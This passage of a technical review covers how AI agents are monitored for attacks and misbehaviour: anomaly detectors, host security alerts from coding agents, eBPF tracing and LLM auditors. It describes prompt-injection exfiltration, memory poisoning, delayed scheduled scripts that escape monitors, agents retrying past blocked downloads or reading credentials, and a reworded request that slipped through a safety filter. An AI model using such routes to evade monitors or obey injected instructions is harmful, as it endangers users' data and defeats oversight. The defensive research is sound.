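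Altered arguments are probably the closest match to an agent that exceeds its authority. Such an agent might delete the wrong person's job or send a file to the wrong address, and the tool would respond normally. The overall recall of 77% is a poor guide to recall on these cases, because more than four in five of the attacks changed both the arguments and the responses.

### One model behind every attack

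The benign runs in RAS-Eval come from eight language models, but all the attacked runs come from one, GLM-4-Flash. A detector could therefore appear to detect attacks when it has only learned to recognise that model's style.

Zavrak tested whether metadata could identify GLM-4-Flash among the benign runs. The AUROC was 0.41, below chance, so the metadata do not seem to reveal the model. The test did not cover content, which the best detectors used. Zavrak acknowledges that the embeddings may contain traces of the model's style, and that the benchmark has too few benign GLM-4-Flash runs for a test on that model alone.

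Another test mixed data sources and added 832 benign runs from a different agent framework. Boosted trees reached an AUROC of 0.986, but the added runs were all benign, so recognising their source was enough to classify them correctly. Zavrak does not treat the result as evidence that mixing sources improves detection.

### Why ATBench was harder

The best AUROC on a second benchmark, ATBench, was only 0.784, from a random forest with 61% recall and a 21% false-positive rate. ATBench has about 1,000 runs and more than 2,000 tools, so most tools appear in few runs. The runs are also short, with a median of two or three tool calls.

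Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate every run in *ATBench*, including the tool calls and the responses, although Zavrak describes both benchmarks as real-world data. Human reviewers rated the runs' realism at 4.09 out of 5, but Li, Luo and colleagues warn against treating them as equivalent to records from deployed agents.

The labels also mean different things. In RAS-Eval, a run counts as attacked if the test software tampered with a call, whether or not the agent then did any harm. In ATBench, a run is unsafe if the agent behaved unsafely, and a safe run may contain an attack that the agent resisted. A detector that flags a run because it contains a prompt injection would be right on RAS-Eval but could raise a false alarm on ATBench, where it has to judge how the agent responded. That is difficult to do from an average of sentence embeddings. Language models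 that judged whole runs also struggled. GPT-5.4, which had the best F1 score, was 73.7% accurate.

For ATBench, Li, Luo and colleagues made paired safe and unsafe runs from the same scenario. Zavrak treated the runs as sharing no tasks and split them at random, so one run of a pair could be in the training set and the other in the test set. This may have lowered the scores, because a detector that memorised a scenario from its unsafe run would tend to misclassify the safe one.

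### TraceAegis: learning an agent's normal workflow

Zavrak's detector needs labelled attacks, which most operators lack. Cutting the labels to a tenth lowered a graph attention network's AUROC on RAS-Eval from 0.944 to 0.800, and pretraining the network on benign runs did not help. Anomaly detectors can learn from benign runs alone.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, tested this approach on two agents with fixed workflows. One takes a patient's symptoms and recommends hospital departments. The other sends purchase requests to the right division of a car manufacturer. TraceAegis builds its profile from benign tool calls recorded at a gateway:

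1. An algorithm arranges the tools in levels according to the order in which the agent normally calls them. The clinic agent first gets a list of symptom keywords, then asks for suitable departments, then fetches a checklist from each department. It can fetch the checklists in any order, so those tools share a level.
2. The system splits each run into short paths through the levels. A visit for both ankle pain and anxiety becomes one path ending in orthopaedics and another ending in psychiatry.
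3. A language model writes a rule for each path, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and merges similar rules into a broader one that also covers arm pain.

TraceAegis first checks whether each path in a new run has appeared before. If so, a language model checks whether the details fit the rule. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic would pass the first check, because the order of steps is familiar, but fail the second, because the clinic doesn't match the symptom. The second check needs only one matching item for each step and ignores unrelated extras, so it might miss a harmful addition to an otherwise normal request.

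For each agent, the researchers collected 1,300 benign runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences of calls, caused by improper requests or malicious tool responses. The other half followed a familiar sequence but had the wrong content, such as psychiatry for back pain. The table shows how many abnormal runs two language models detected with and without TraceAegis, out of 150 in each row.

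| Agent and anomaly | GPT-OSS-120B alone | GPT-OSS-120B with TraceAegis | DeepSeek-V3 alone | DeepSeek-V3 with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, unfamiliar sequence | 113 | 142 | 120 | 141 |
| Clinic, wrong content | 120 | 149 | 113 | 148 |
| Procurement, unfamiliar sequence | 134 | 150 | 143 | 150 |
| Procurement, wrong content | 13 | 130 | 84 | 130 |

TraceAegis helped most with detecting wrong content in procurement. A language model can roughly predict which department treats back pain, but it cannot predict which division of a particular company buys supplier audits without examples of normal requests.

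Liu and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, but their precision and accuracy figures are consistent with a test of 300 benign runs per agent. If so, TraceAegis wrongly flagged between 10 and 23 of each agent's benign runs with these two models, or about 3% to 8%. For the clinic agent, GPT-OSS-120B alone would have flagged about six, so TraceAegis's higher recall came with more false alarms. With a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis would have flagged about 108 of the clinic agent's benign runs, or about 36%.

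When the runs were not split into short paths, F1 for the clinic agent fell from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B. In one example without the split, the language model merged gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology visits into a single muddled rule. Removing the rules but keeping the paths reduced F1 only to 0.892.

The researchers also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The company's red team altered 140 runs, for example by making the agent write its report before verifying the results, or by replacing a link to code with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis detected 132 of them, or 94%. The paper doesn't report the number of false alarms for this test. The attacks also disrupted a fixed five-stage workflow, which suits a detector that learns such workflows. TraceAegis would probably raise more false alarms on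 a general coding agent, because that kind of agent chooses its own steps.

TraceAegis can also miss the source of an attack when that source never passes through a tool call. An attacker might plant false information in an agent's long-term memory, and some agents retrieve memories automatically instead of calling a tool. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out that no detector limited to the tool-call log can observe that retrieval, though such a detector may still observe the harmful call that follows.

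### LumiMAS: combining workload and text

LumiMAS (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring system for teams of agents, uses the models' outputs as well as records of tool use. It relies on autoencoders, neural networks trained here to compress and then reconstruct the records of benign runs. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar patterns well, so a large error suggests that a run is abnormal. One autoencoder uses workload figures, such as running time, tool use and the amount of text. Another uses sentence embeddings of the models' outputs, and a third combines the compressed versions of both.

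The most useful evidence depended on the attack. In one test, a malicious website lured agents into following link after link. Workload figures reflected this extra activity, giving 97% recall with a 9% false-positive rate. Metadata can therefore be enough when an attack changes how much an agent does, which the attacks in RAS-Eval did not.

In another test, the researchers planted false information in a database that the agents consulted. The workload detector wrongly flagged 75% of benign runs, the text detector 28% and the combined detector 65%. The combined detector also had lower recall than the text detector, at 61% compared with 71%, so adding the uninformative workload data made detection worse than using text alone.

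Averaged over all the tests, the combined detector had 77% recall and a 27% false-positive rate. Solomon and colleagues trained the autoencoders only on benign runs, but chose the alarm threshold using a validation set that was half failures. An operator choosing a threshold the same way would therefore still need some labelled examples of failures.

### The source of the 66.7% false-positive rate

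Zavrak cites an earlier study of OpenTelemetry traces as having a 66.7% false-positive rate on benign data, and lists its method as boosted trees or a random forest. But the study, *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026), describes fine-tuning a language model with eight billion parameters on 80,851 examples, including 35,026 synthetic traces. Del Rosario tested the model on 30 traces, half of them benign.

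The model could label each trace "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious", but it never used "benign". It labelled 10 of the 15 benign traces malicious, which is the source of the 66.7%, and the other five suspicious. It labelled nine of the 15 malicious traces malicious and six suspicious. The model therefore flagged every trace if "suspicious" counts as an alarm, and a larger share of benign traces than of malicious ones if only "malicious" counts.

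In one false alarm, the model classified a routine job as data theft after an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. But when an agent read a password file and sent it to attacker.com, the model labelled this only suspicious.

Del Rosario blames the training data and estimates that 90% of it concerned attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown, where about 18% of the examples come from general datasets on helpful answers. The training data did contain few benign workflow traces, which is a plausible cause, but Del Rosario did not test this by retraining the model on balanced data.

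Del Rosario tried a new prompt, which stated that most business workflows are harmless and included worked examples closely resembling the report job and the password theft. The totals did not change. Del Rosario concludes that prompting cannot correct a bias from training, but that is a strong claim to base on one prompt, one model and 30 traces. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because 10 out of 15 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 88%.

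The same fine-tuning had taught the model to answer questions about attacks, raising its score on a multiple-choice security test from 43% to 74%, but the model still could not recognise ordinary activity as benign.

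## Coding agents on real computers: misleading host alerts and the missing context

Many coding agents run on their users' own computers, where security software already monitors for intruders. This software records which programs start, which files they open and which commands they run, and checks these events against rules. Many of these rules are designed to catch human attackers, but a coding agent can trigger them during ordinary work.

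*When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, describes alerts from customers' Windows machines over seven days in June 2026. The alerts were about programs that an AI agent had started directly or through other programs. The agents included Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex.

### A week of alerts from customers' machines

A blocking rule stops an action, while a silent rule only records it. Sophos grouped the hits for each kind of rule using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

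| Category | What the rules look for | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential access | Theft of passwords or keys | 56.2% | Under 10% |
| Execution | Running malicious code | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion | Hiding from security software | 4.1% or less | 38.5% |
| Command and control | An attacker communicating with a machine they have broken into | 4.1% or less | 34.0% |

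The shares are based on the number of machines, not alerts, so a machine with one hit in a category counts as much as a machine with 100.

The categories describe what the rules are meant to detect, so the 34.0% for command and control does not mean that agents were contacting attackers' servers. Sophos attributes the silent hits to agents that made network calls, started other programs and wrote commands resembling those of attackers.

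Another 4.1% of blocking hits came from rules that apply when the software detects a possible attack. In every such case that Sophos examined, an agent was trying to run a program that had a low reputation score but did not appear malicious. Coding agents could trigger these rules often, because programs they have just written have not yet built a reputation.

### How ordinary work resembles an intrusion

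The most frequently triggered credential rule accounted for 42.6% of the hits in that category. It fires when a program uses a Windows function to decrypt credentials saved in a browser, which a thief might do to take over the user's accounts. GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents, does the same when it connects an agent to a browser. Sophos considers the GStack example almost certainly benign but thinks the alert was justified.

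Another case is harder to judge. Claude Code closed several browser processes, ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials, and used a Windows command to list other saved credentials. The user had started the agent with an option that skips its permission prompts. Sophos writes that the credential listing alone would be enough for an analyst to call the customer. Sophos does not establish whether anything malicious happened, and the alert would look the same whether the user had asked for help with a forgotten password or the agent had followed instructions from a web page.

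Some rules depend on the style of a command. One rule, more than five years old, detects a way of formatting text that attackers have used to disguise commands. AI agents now write commands with similar formatting, and Sophos has narrowed the rule to reduce false alarms.

Agents also keep trying when something fails. In one case, Codex tried to download an installer from the official Python website. It used a built-in Windows tool that attackers also use for downloads, and the security software blocked it. Codex tried again a second later and several more times about ten minutes after that, then switched to a different built-in tool, which the software also blocked.

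Sophos points out that defenders could once tell a human attacker from a simple script by whether the intruder switched tools after a block. Benign agents now routinely switch tools too, so this behaviour is weaker evidence of an attack than it was. A risk score that adds points for every alert would keep rising during these retries, even though they all serve one harmless purpose.

### What one week of alerts cannot show

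The figures omit the number of agents observed and the number of machines that ran agents without any alert. The 56.2% is a share of blocking hits, so it does not measure how often a coding agent triggers a credential rule.

The sample may also be small. The three published blocking percentages could come from as few as 73 machines, with 41 counted under credential access, 21 under execution and three under the rules for suspected attacks. A much larger total would also fit, and one machine could appear in several categories.

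Sophos also did not publish verified labels. Its analysts judged individual examples from the commands and the programs involved, and sometimes could not reach a conclusion. In one case, Cursor tried to add a script to the Windows startup folder. The name suggested a connection to a file-conversion application, but the analysts did not have the script's contents and could not confirm its purpose.

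The examples are good evidence that benign agents can set off these rules, but they don't show how often this happens. Calculating a false-positive rate would require labels and a count of benign runs, which the data lack. The data also include no comparison with similar machines without agents, whose users might trigger some of the same rules. Sophos presents the data as a first look and says that the shift in what counts as normal is "not large yet".

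### Why some rules should keep firing

Security teams could exempt known agents from detection rules those agents often trigger. Sophos supports this for some rules, but argues that others should still apply to agents because the activity is risky whoever does it. Its examples include decrypting browser credentials, adding programs to the startup folder and trying one download tool after another.

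This argument is strongest for credentials. An agent that decrypts saved passwords for a legitimate task may expose them to other software, and a prompt injection could direct the same agent to send them elsewhere. If the security team had exempted the agent by name, the exemption would cover the theft too.

The argument is weaker for repeated downloads from a trusted site. Blocking them may protect nothing, and the agent may keep trying and create more alerts.

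A company can also block an action without treating it as a break-in. In the GStack example, the software could keep the credentials encrypted and tell the user why, without sending an analyst to look for an intruder. The same alert is a false alarm if the company is counting intrusions but a correct detection if it forbids agents to decrypt passwords, so any false-positive rate for these rules would depend on what the company is trying to detect.

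### Programs that behave alike

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives a more general reason why behaviour can be misleading. The paper aims to detect AI agents that employees run without approval. It separates a program's behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, from its identity, which includes the names of the software and of the services it contacts.

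Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they behave the same way but have different identities. For example, one script might repeatedly contact a language model and run commands, while another contacts an ordinary web service in the same pattern and runs the same commands. A detector that uses only behaviour must give both the same verdict, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the ordinary script.

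Canale and Soulis tested this on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine benign workloads. Two simple rules based on processes and connections flagged every benign twin. Their tool, Agent Detector, also checks whether the remote service is a known language-model provider. It flagged none of the twins and detected every agent in most of its five runs.

However, Agent Detector sometimes has only a few minutes to identify the provider. Many providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the tool relies on Windows' temporary record of recently visited domain names, which kept the relevant entries for one to five minutes. The tool normally scans once an hour, and a single scan had about a one-in-three chance of catching an agent that worked intermittently.

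Canale and Soulis acknowledge that real agents and ordinary scripts may differ in finer details, such as the pause between a model's response and the next command, but they did not test a detector that uses them.

Even after identifying a program as an AI agent, an analyst needs to know what the user asked for and what the agent read to judge whether it is doing harm.

### AgentSight: matching prompts with system events

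AgentSight is designed to supply this context by matching prompts with system events. It uses eBPF, a facility of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel. The kernel checks that these programs are safe before running them. They can then record events such as a process starting or a file being opened, without any change to the agent.

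AgentSight also uses eBPF to watch the functions that encrypt and decrypt the agent's network traffic. It copies prompts just before encryption and responses just after decryption, so it records readable text without breaking the encryption. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent's own processes and their descendants.

AgentSight then links the model's responses to system events in three ways:

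- Process ancestry: it tracks which process started which, so it can trace a command back to the agent through several intermediate programs.
- Timing: it looks for events within a window of 100–500 milliseconds after a response from the model.
- Matching arguments: it looks for file names, web addresses or commands from the response in the system events that follow.

Suppose a model's response contains an instruction to run build.sh, and 200 milliseconds later a process that the agent started opens build.sh. The timing, the process's origin and the file name all connect the response to the event. These links can still be wrong, for example if two tasks use files with the same name at about the same time. *AgentSight* claims that its method definitively establishes causes, but it also calls the real-time linking heuristic, which is more accurate.

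The researchers tested the system with a prompt injection. They told a coding agent to download and build a software project whose instructions pointed to a web page. The page contained hidden instructions to read the computer's account file and send it to an outside server, as if this were part of the build.

AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the page visit to the outgoing transfer, and merged them into 37. It then gave these to a second language model instructed to act as a security analyst. That model gave the run a high attack score and concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

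The demonstration is useful because the verdict depends on both streams. The system events alone show that a process read a file and sent data, and the prompts show that the user had asked only for a build. But the demonstration covered only one, fairly obvious attack. The *AgentSight* paper does not measure recall or a false-positive rate, so it is unclear how the second model would judge a benign build that uploads a crash report or downloads a component from an unfamiliar server.

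In the paper's speed tests, AgentSight added 3.4% to the time Claude Code needed to study a code repository, 4.9% to a code-writing task and 0.4% to compiling a project, a mean of 2.9%. Each task's figure is based on only three runs with AgentSight and three without. The 1.1-second difference on the code-writing task could partly reflect normal variation in the model's response time.

### When the effect comes hours later

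Ancestry and timing fail to link an action to an agent if the agent sets it up for another program to carry out later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an agent writes a script and schedules it to run an hour later. The system's scheduler then runs the script, which gives the attacker remote access. The scheduler does not descend from the agent, and an hour is far outside AgentSight's time window.

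AgentLoupe, which also uses eBPF, labels each exchange with the model. If the agent writes a file after a particular prompt, the file gets that prompt's label, and so does any program that later opens or runs the file. An analyst can then trace the scheduler's action back to the original prompt.

Labels can spread too far. If an agent edits a configuration file that many programs read, all those programs could inherit the agent's label. AgentLoupe limits this by creating a new label for every independent prompt and recording only a link to the older label.

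Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In one, it traced the scheduled script to the request that produced it. In the other, one session planted a harmful instruction in a file that a later session read, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions. A language model then rated both attacks at threat level 5, with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90.

Neither attack tests whether the same model would give a low rating to a harmless scheduled job, such as a nightly backup that an agent set up for its user. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels spread wrongly or fail to spread. They base their claim that AgentSight would miss these attacks on its design, and leave a direct comparison to future work.

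Following the labels also takes more time. AgentLoupe lengthened three coding tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same machine. AgentSight's mean increase in this test was again 2.9%.

*ActPlane* (2026) goes further by enforcing rules on the agent's system actions. It also tracks information as it moves between processes and files, so a company could use it to forbid a combination of actions, such as reading a secret and then connecting to an outside server. Both kinds of tool depend on an uncompromised kernel. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes another eBPF monitor, explicitly assumes that the agent has not gained control of the kernel.

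### A test with 4,047 runs

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests on a much larger scale whether system events improve detection. Its dataset, ACE, contains 4,047 runs of Claude Code using Claude Haiku 4.5. Each run includes the system calls, the conversation, the tool calls and the tools available to the agent. The attacks include tampered tools, prompt injections in files and web pages, and harmful requests from users.

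Each task ran in its own container (an isolated environment on the same machine) with its own recorder, which avoided AgentSight's matching problem. In a check of 30 tasks run in groups of three, none of the 8,240 recorded events ended up in the wrong run's log.

Ten detectors were trained or prompted with application records alone, system calls alone, or both. One family of attacks was held out at a time to test the detectors on unfamiliar attacks. The table shows the average AUROC for four of the detectors, along with Falco, a widely used open-source rule engine for Linux that reads only system calls.

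| Detector | Application records | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN (neural network for tables) | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fine-tuned language model) | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (fine-tuned language model) | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |
| Falco's default rules | – | 0.572 | – |

Seven of the ten detectors performed best with both kinds of record. Llama's score, however, fell sharply when it also received the application records.

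Falco's result supports the concern raised by the Windows alerts. King and colleagues scored each run by how many different Falco rules it triggered, and the AUROC was barely better than chance. Unlike Sophos, they had labelled runs, so they could measure how poorly general-purpose rules separate harmful agents from harmless ones. Falco's rules differ from those in the Windows study, so the AUROC does not apply directly to the Windows rules.

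The system-call counts help explain the difficulty. The median benign run and the median malicious run both started seven programs and contacted 11 outside addresses. Large differences appeared only among the most active runs. At the 99th percentile, benign runs started 63 programs and malicious runs 23,453. Attacks designed to exhaust the computer's resources probably account for much of that gap.

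### Different attacks leave evidence in different places

In one group of attacks, a tampered tool read credentials and copied them into a log file. Neither step appeared in the agent's conversation, and the detectors' average AUROC was only 0.586 with application records, compared to 0.976 with system calls.

Another group inserted misleading references into documents that the agent retrieved. This changed the text but had little effect on the operating system, so detectors scored 0.906 with application records and 0.703 with system calls. A company that collects only one of these streams could therefore detect one of these attacks well and the other badly. The detectors had seen similar attacks in training, so their scores are probably higher than they would be for new attacks.

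The labels may favour system calls. King and colleagues counted an attack as malicious only if the records showed that it had taken effect. For 70 of their 141 attack designs, they checked this using system calls alone, so any attack they counted was certain to leave evidence there. They repeated the comparison on 239 malicious runs whose effects appeared at least partly in the application records. System calls still gave better results for the fine-tuned language models and the neural networks for tables, so the labels probably do not explain the whole advantage.

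The scoring also left out 396 ambiguous runs, in which the agent used a tampered tool or read planted content but the attack's expected effect did not appear. Counting them as malicious changed the scores only slightly. King and colleagues counted runs in which the agent never touched the tampered material as negative. When they counted these as malicious instead, XGBoost's score with both streams fell from 0.850 to 0.709. This suggests the detectors are better at finding attacks that have happened than compromised tools the agent has not used.

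The TabPFN detector also did worse when the agent changed. On 592 runs with a different model and simpler agent software, its score with both streams dropped to 0.662, while XGBoost scored 0.842. King and colleagues traced the drop to one feature, the number of temporary files. Claude Code always creates some, but the other agent created none in 57% of its runs.

ACE shows that having both streams for a whole run helps, but does not test whether AgentSight accurately matches individual responses and events. Its method of separating runs also does not cover agents built into code editors or desktop applications. Cursor is one such agent, so the method would not work for at least some of the machines in the Windows alerts.

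### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google offers a commercial service that looks for suspicious behaviour in agents' records. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, reported in September that the service was in private preview, so customers had to request access.

According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the service analyses logs and traces in three layers:

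1. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models look for unusual runs.
2. A further analysis examines the flagged runs, gives a verdict and explains it in plain language. Pogorelec reports that a language model does this.
3. A closer analysis covers individual tool calls and their arguments.

The service looks for misuse of tools, abuse of permissions, failures that spread between agents, agents that abandon their assigned role, and excessive use of computing resources. Some of these are faults rather than attacks, so an agent stuck in a loop could trigger an alert even though nobody intended harm.

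The analysis runs separately from the agent's work, so it does not slow the agent down, but the service may report a harmful action only after it has happened.

Customers can use the service only for agents they build with Google's Python development kit and run on Google's platform. They must store the logs in the United States and record the full text of prompts and responses. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave that text out by default, so some customers would have to start collecting sensitive content.

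Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that manages an inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. There are no errors and no clear breach of policy, but the pattern is unusual. Whether it is harmful depends on who the user is, who might be an employee checking stock or a competitor copying the catalogue.

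Each finding has a confidence score from 0 to 1, which Google Cloud describes as the likelihood that the run contains a true anomaly. The documentation includes no recall or false-positive rate, and no test results for checking whether the scores are calibrated. Even a calibrated score would not be the probability of an attack, because a benign run can be anomalous.

Google has a separate service that monitors the machine itself. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes how this service collects events while an agent runs and analyses scripts for malicious code. Both services send their findings to the same security dashboard, where an analyst can compare a suspicious conversation with suspicious activity on the machine.

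Pogorelec quotes a Google engineer telling customers that the company also plans to let them write their own detectors in ordinary language and check the detectors' accuracy on past traffic. To measure accuracy this way, a customer would first need to know which of its past runs were harmful.

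## Cheap rules first, then a language model: a two-stage audit

Zhang and colleagues built a system that, like Google's service, starts with checks that take little compute. Fixed rules select some of an agent's pending actions, and a language model audits each selected action before it takes place. The researchers measured the system's errors and its cost.

### Why auditing every action is expensive

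Model providers charge for the tokens a model reads and writes, and an auditor has to read earlier steps to judge an action in context. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if the auditor re-reads the whole run at every step, the total it reads grows roughly with the square of the run's length. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the auditor reads 55,000 tokens over 10 steps and about 5 million over 100.

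An operator can save money by giving the auditor less to read, but less context may make its verdicts less accurate. More context also creates a security risk, because an attacker can use the agent's reasoning or a tool's output to mislead the model judging the agent (*ScopeJudge*, 2026).

### What the rules select and what the auditor reads

Zhang and colleagues call their set of rules a gate. A single-event rule checks only the pending action. It can match the action's type, such as a shell command or a message, or a text pattern in its arguments. A sequence rule also requires a match earlier in the run. For example, it might select a deletion only if a colleague had asked for it.

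When a rule fires, the auditor receives the task description, a description of the rule and a fixed number of the agent's most recent records. The fixed number keeps audits from using more and more tokens over a long run. The records follow AgentTrace's schema, so they include the agent's reasoning, which Anthropic withholds from its own classifier. To save tokens, the system shortens ordinary tool output, such as web pages, but keeps the agent's commands and messages in full. This shortening could remove a prompt injection hidden far down a page.

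The auditor labels each action benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the run after one malicious verdict, or after suspicious verdicts on three different actions. It then blocks the pending action, terminates the agent and writes an incident report.

A false alarm therefore ends a legitimate task. In Claude Code, by contrast, a blocked agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. The software stops the agent and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so most false alarms lead to one retry.

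### Tuning the rules and the prompt

The gate started with one rule, which selected every action that could change something or send information out, and the auditor started with a generic prompt. Another language model, the optimiser, then revised the rules and the prompt together. It worked for five rounds on 80 runs, half of them unsafe, and received examples of missed harm and false alarms in each round. The researchers told it to describe general behaviour and not to include file names or other details from the examples.

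They kept a revision only if it raised this score:

J = recall − false-positive rate − λ × C/C₀

C is the average number of audit tokens per run, and C₀ is that average for the starting configuration. The weight λ, set at 0.1, controls how much token use lowers the score. The score rose from 0.475 − 0.050 − 0.100 = 0.325 to 0.950 − 0.075 − 0.046 = 0.829.

Almost all of this gain came from recall. Cutting token use by more than half added only about 0.05 to the score. Like the thresholds in the 2009 card-fraud system, the formula does not account for how rare harmful runs are.

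### The OpenAgentSafety test

The runs came from *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 356 workplace tasks in which an agent uses a real shell, file system and browser inside an isolated container. Language models play the agent's colleagues and customers, some of whom make improper requests. In one task, a fired employee asks the agent to make a private code repository public.

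Zhang and colleagues replayed published runs by four models, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the auditor. The 149 test runs covered 72 tasks that the optimiser had not seen.

| Configuration | Unsafe runs flagged (of 81) | Safe runs flagged (of 68) | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of every action | 66 (81.5%) | 8 (11.8%) | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Untuned gate and prompt | 30 (37.0%) | 9 (13.2%) | 6.64 | 34,000 |
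| Tuned gate and prompt | 59 (72.8%) | 4 (5.9%) | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than the audit of every action. Uncached input also fell by 69%, so the saving was not just in cached text, which a model has recently processed and providers usually charge less for.

The untuned gate sent the auditor about four-fifths as many actions as the full audit did, yet the system caught fewer than half as many unsafe runs. The skipped actions probably can't account for the whole drop, so the generic prompt is a more likely cause. The paper doesn't specify which prompt the full audit used. If the full audit used the tuned prompt, much of the benefit of tuning came from better instructions and less from choosing the right actions.

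### Where the tuned gate missed harm

The full audit caught 10 unsafe runs that the tuned gate missed, while the tuned gate caught 3 that the full audit missed. Both missed another 12.

In five of the ten, the gate skipped the action that had triggered the full audit's alarm. These actions were a software upgrade, a Python call outside the gate's keyword list, a final report that no rule covered, and two browser clicks that the benchmark had recorded without the button's text. In the other five, the auditor examined the relevant actions but judged them more mildly or marked too few as suspicious.

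Each stage can therefore add misses of its own, as the second stage of Anthropic's classifier did.

Even an imperfect audit may be better than asking users to approve each action. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

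### Did the gate really halve false alarms?

The false-positive rate fell from 11.8% to 5.9%, a difference of four runs. The 95% confidence intervals, about 5% to 22% and 2% to 14%, overlap considerably.

The tuned configuration did much worse on a separate validation set, where it flagged eight of 33 safe runs (24.2%), compared with four for the untuned configuration. This set should have been easier, since 32 of its 51 tasks also appeared in the tuning data, with runs by other models. Zhang and colleagues explain that some benign runs in the set repeatedly received verdicts of "suspicious". Across both sets, the tuned configuration flagged 12 of 101 safe runs, or about 12%.

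The rule that flags a run with three suspicious verdicts caused five of the eight false alarms on the validation set and added only two correct detections. On the test set, it added eight correct detections and one false alarm. Its value seems to depend heavily on the kind of work the agents do.

Anthropic's safety filters sometimes stopped the auditor from processing a request. In one case, the task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently" every few seconds. Removing that word got the request through, but rewriting the audit instructions did not. The researchers counted every refusal as a flag, and 14 of the tuned gate's 59 correct detections depended on this choice. The table shows how the test results change under other rules for counting refusals.

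| Flagging rule | Full audit: recall | Full audit: false-positive rate | Tuned gate: recall | Tuned gate: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 81.5% | 11.8% | 72.8% | 5.9% |
| Refusals ignored | at least 64.2% | at least 8.8% | at least 55.6% | at least 4.4% |
| Three suspicious verdicts not enough | 61.7% | 7.4% | 63.0% | 4.4% |

The figures without refusals are minimums because the audit stopped after a refusal, and a later action might have led to a flag. The full audit examines more actions per run, so it has more chances to reach three suspicious verdicts. Removing only the three-verdict rule eliminates its advantage in recall.

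The tuned system explicitly judged at most 37 of the 81 unsafe runs (46%) to be malicious. Blocking an action after a refusal is a sensible precaution, but detections made this way depend on a filter the operator does not control. A security company whose agents handle malicious code every day might see many refusals on legitimate work.

### How the choice of runs affects the results

OpenAgentSafety labels each run in two ways. A script checks the final state of the files and websites for harm, and GPT-4.1 judges the agent's reasoning and actions. Zhang and colleagues counted a run as unsafe only if the script found harm and GPT-4.1 reported a completed unsafe action, and as safe only if both labels were safe. Four models attempting all 356 tasks would produce 1,424 runs, but only 303 met either condition.

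This excluded runs in which the agent attempted something harmful but failed. In practice, a monitor would encounter such runs and have to classify them before the outcome is clear.

The selection also favours language-model auditors, because an unsafe run entered the test only if another language model had already flagged the harm. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 often missed harm when the agent carried out an unsafe request without openly agreeing to it. In a sample of GPT-4o runs, human reviewers labelled 71.7% unsafe, while GPT-4.1 labelled 35.9% unsafe.

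GPT-4.1 also labelled too many runs safe. The human reviewers judged at least 65% of the runs with that label to be unsafe. The script's check would remove some of these unsafe runs from the safe group, but it can't detect harm that leaves no trace in the final state. Some of the reported false alarms may therefore have correctly flagged unsafe runs.

### Two simulated teams of agents

Zhang and colleagues also ran two simulations with teams of agents. In one, an attacker's agent outside the system sent messages to a public-facing agent to obtain a secret key. In the other, a compromised agent tried to get another agent to destroy a data store by presenting the command as routine maintenance.

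Each simulation had ten attack runs and ten benign ones. With or without the gate, the auditor flagged all 20 attacks at the harmful action and none of the benign runs. The gate reduced token use by 82% in the first simulation and 86% in the second, mostly because its rules rarely fired on benign runs.

The lack of false alarms is weak evidence, because the benign runs contained no legitimate sensitive operations, such as an authorised deletion. The samples are also small, so ten detections out of ten are consistent with a true recall as low as 69%.

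### Alarms that come too early

When measuring recall, flagging an unsafe run usually counts as a success even if the alarm came on a harmless action before the agent did anything wrong. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *StepShield* using 9,429 generated runs of coding agents. They marked the step where each unsafe run went wrong and counted an alarm as timely if it came at that step or within the next three.

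A set of 847 pattern rules had 86% recall, but only 23% of its detections were timely, about the same as random timing (24%). More than three-quarters of its alarms came before the violation.

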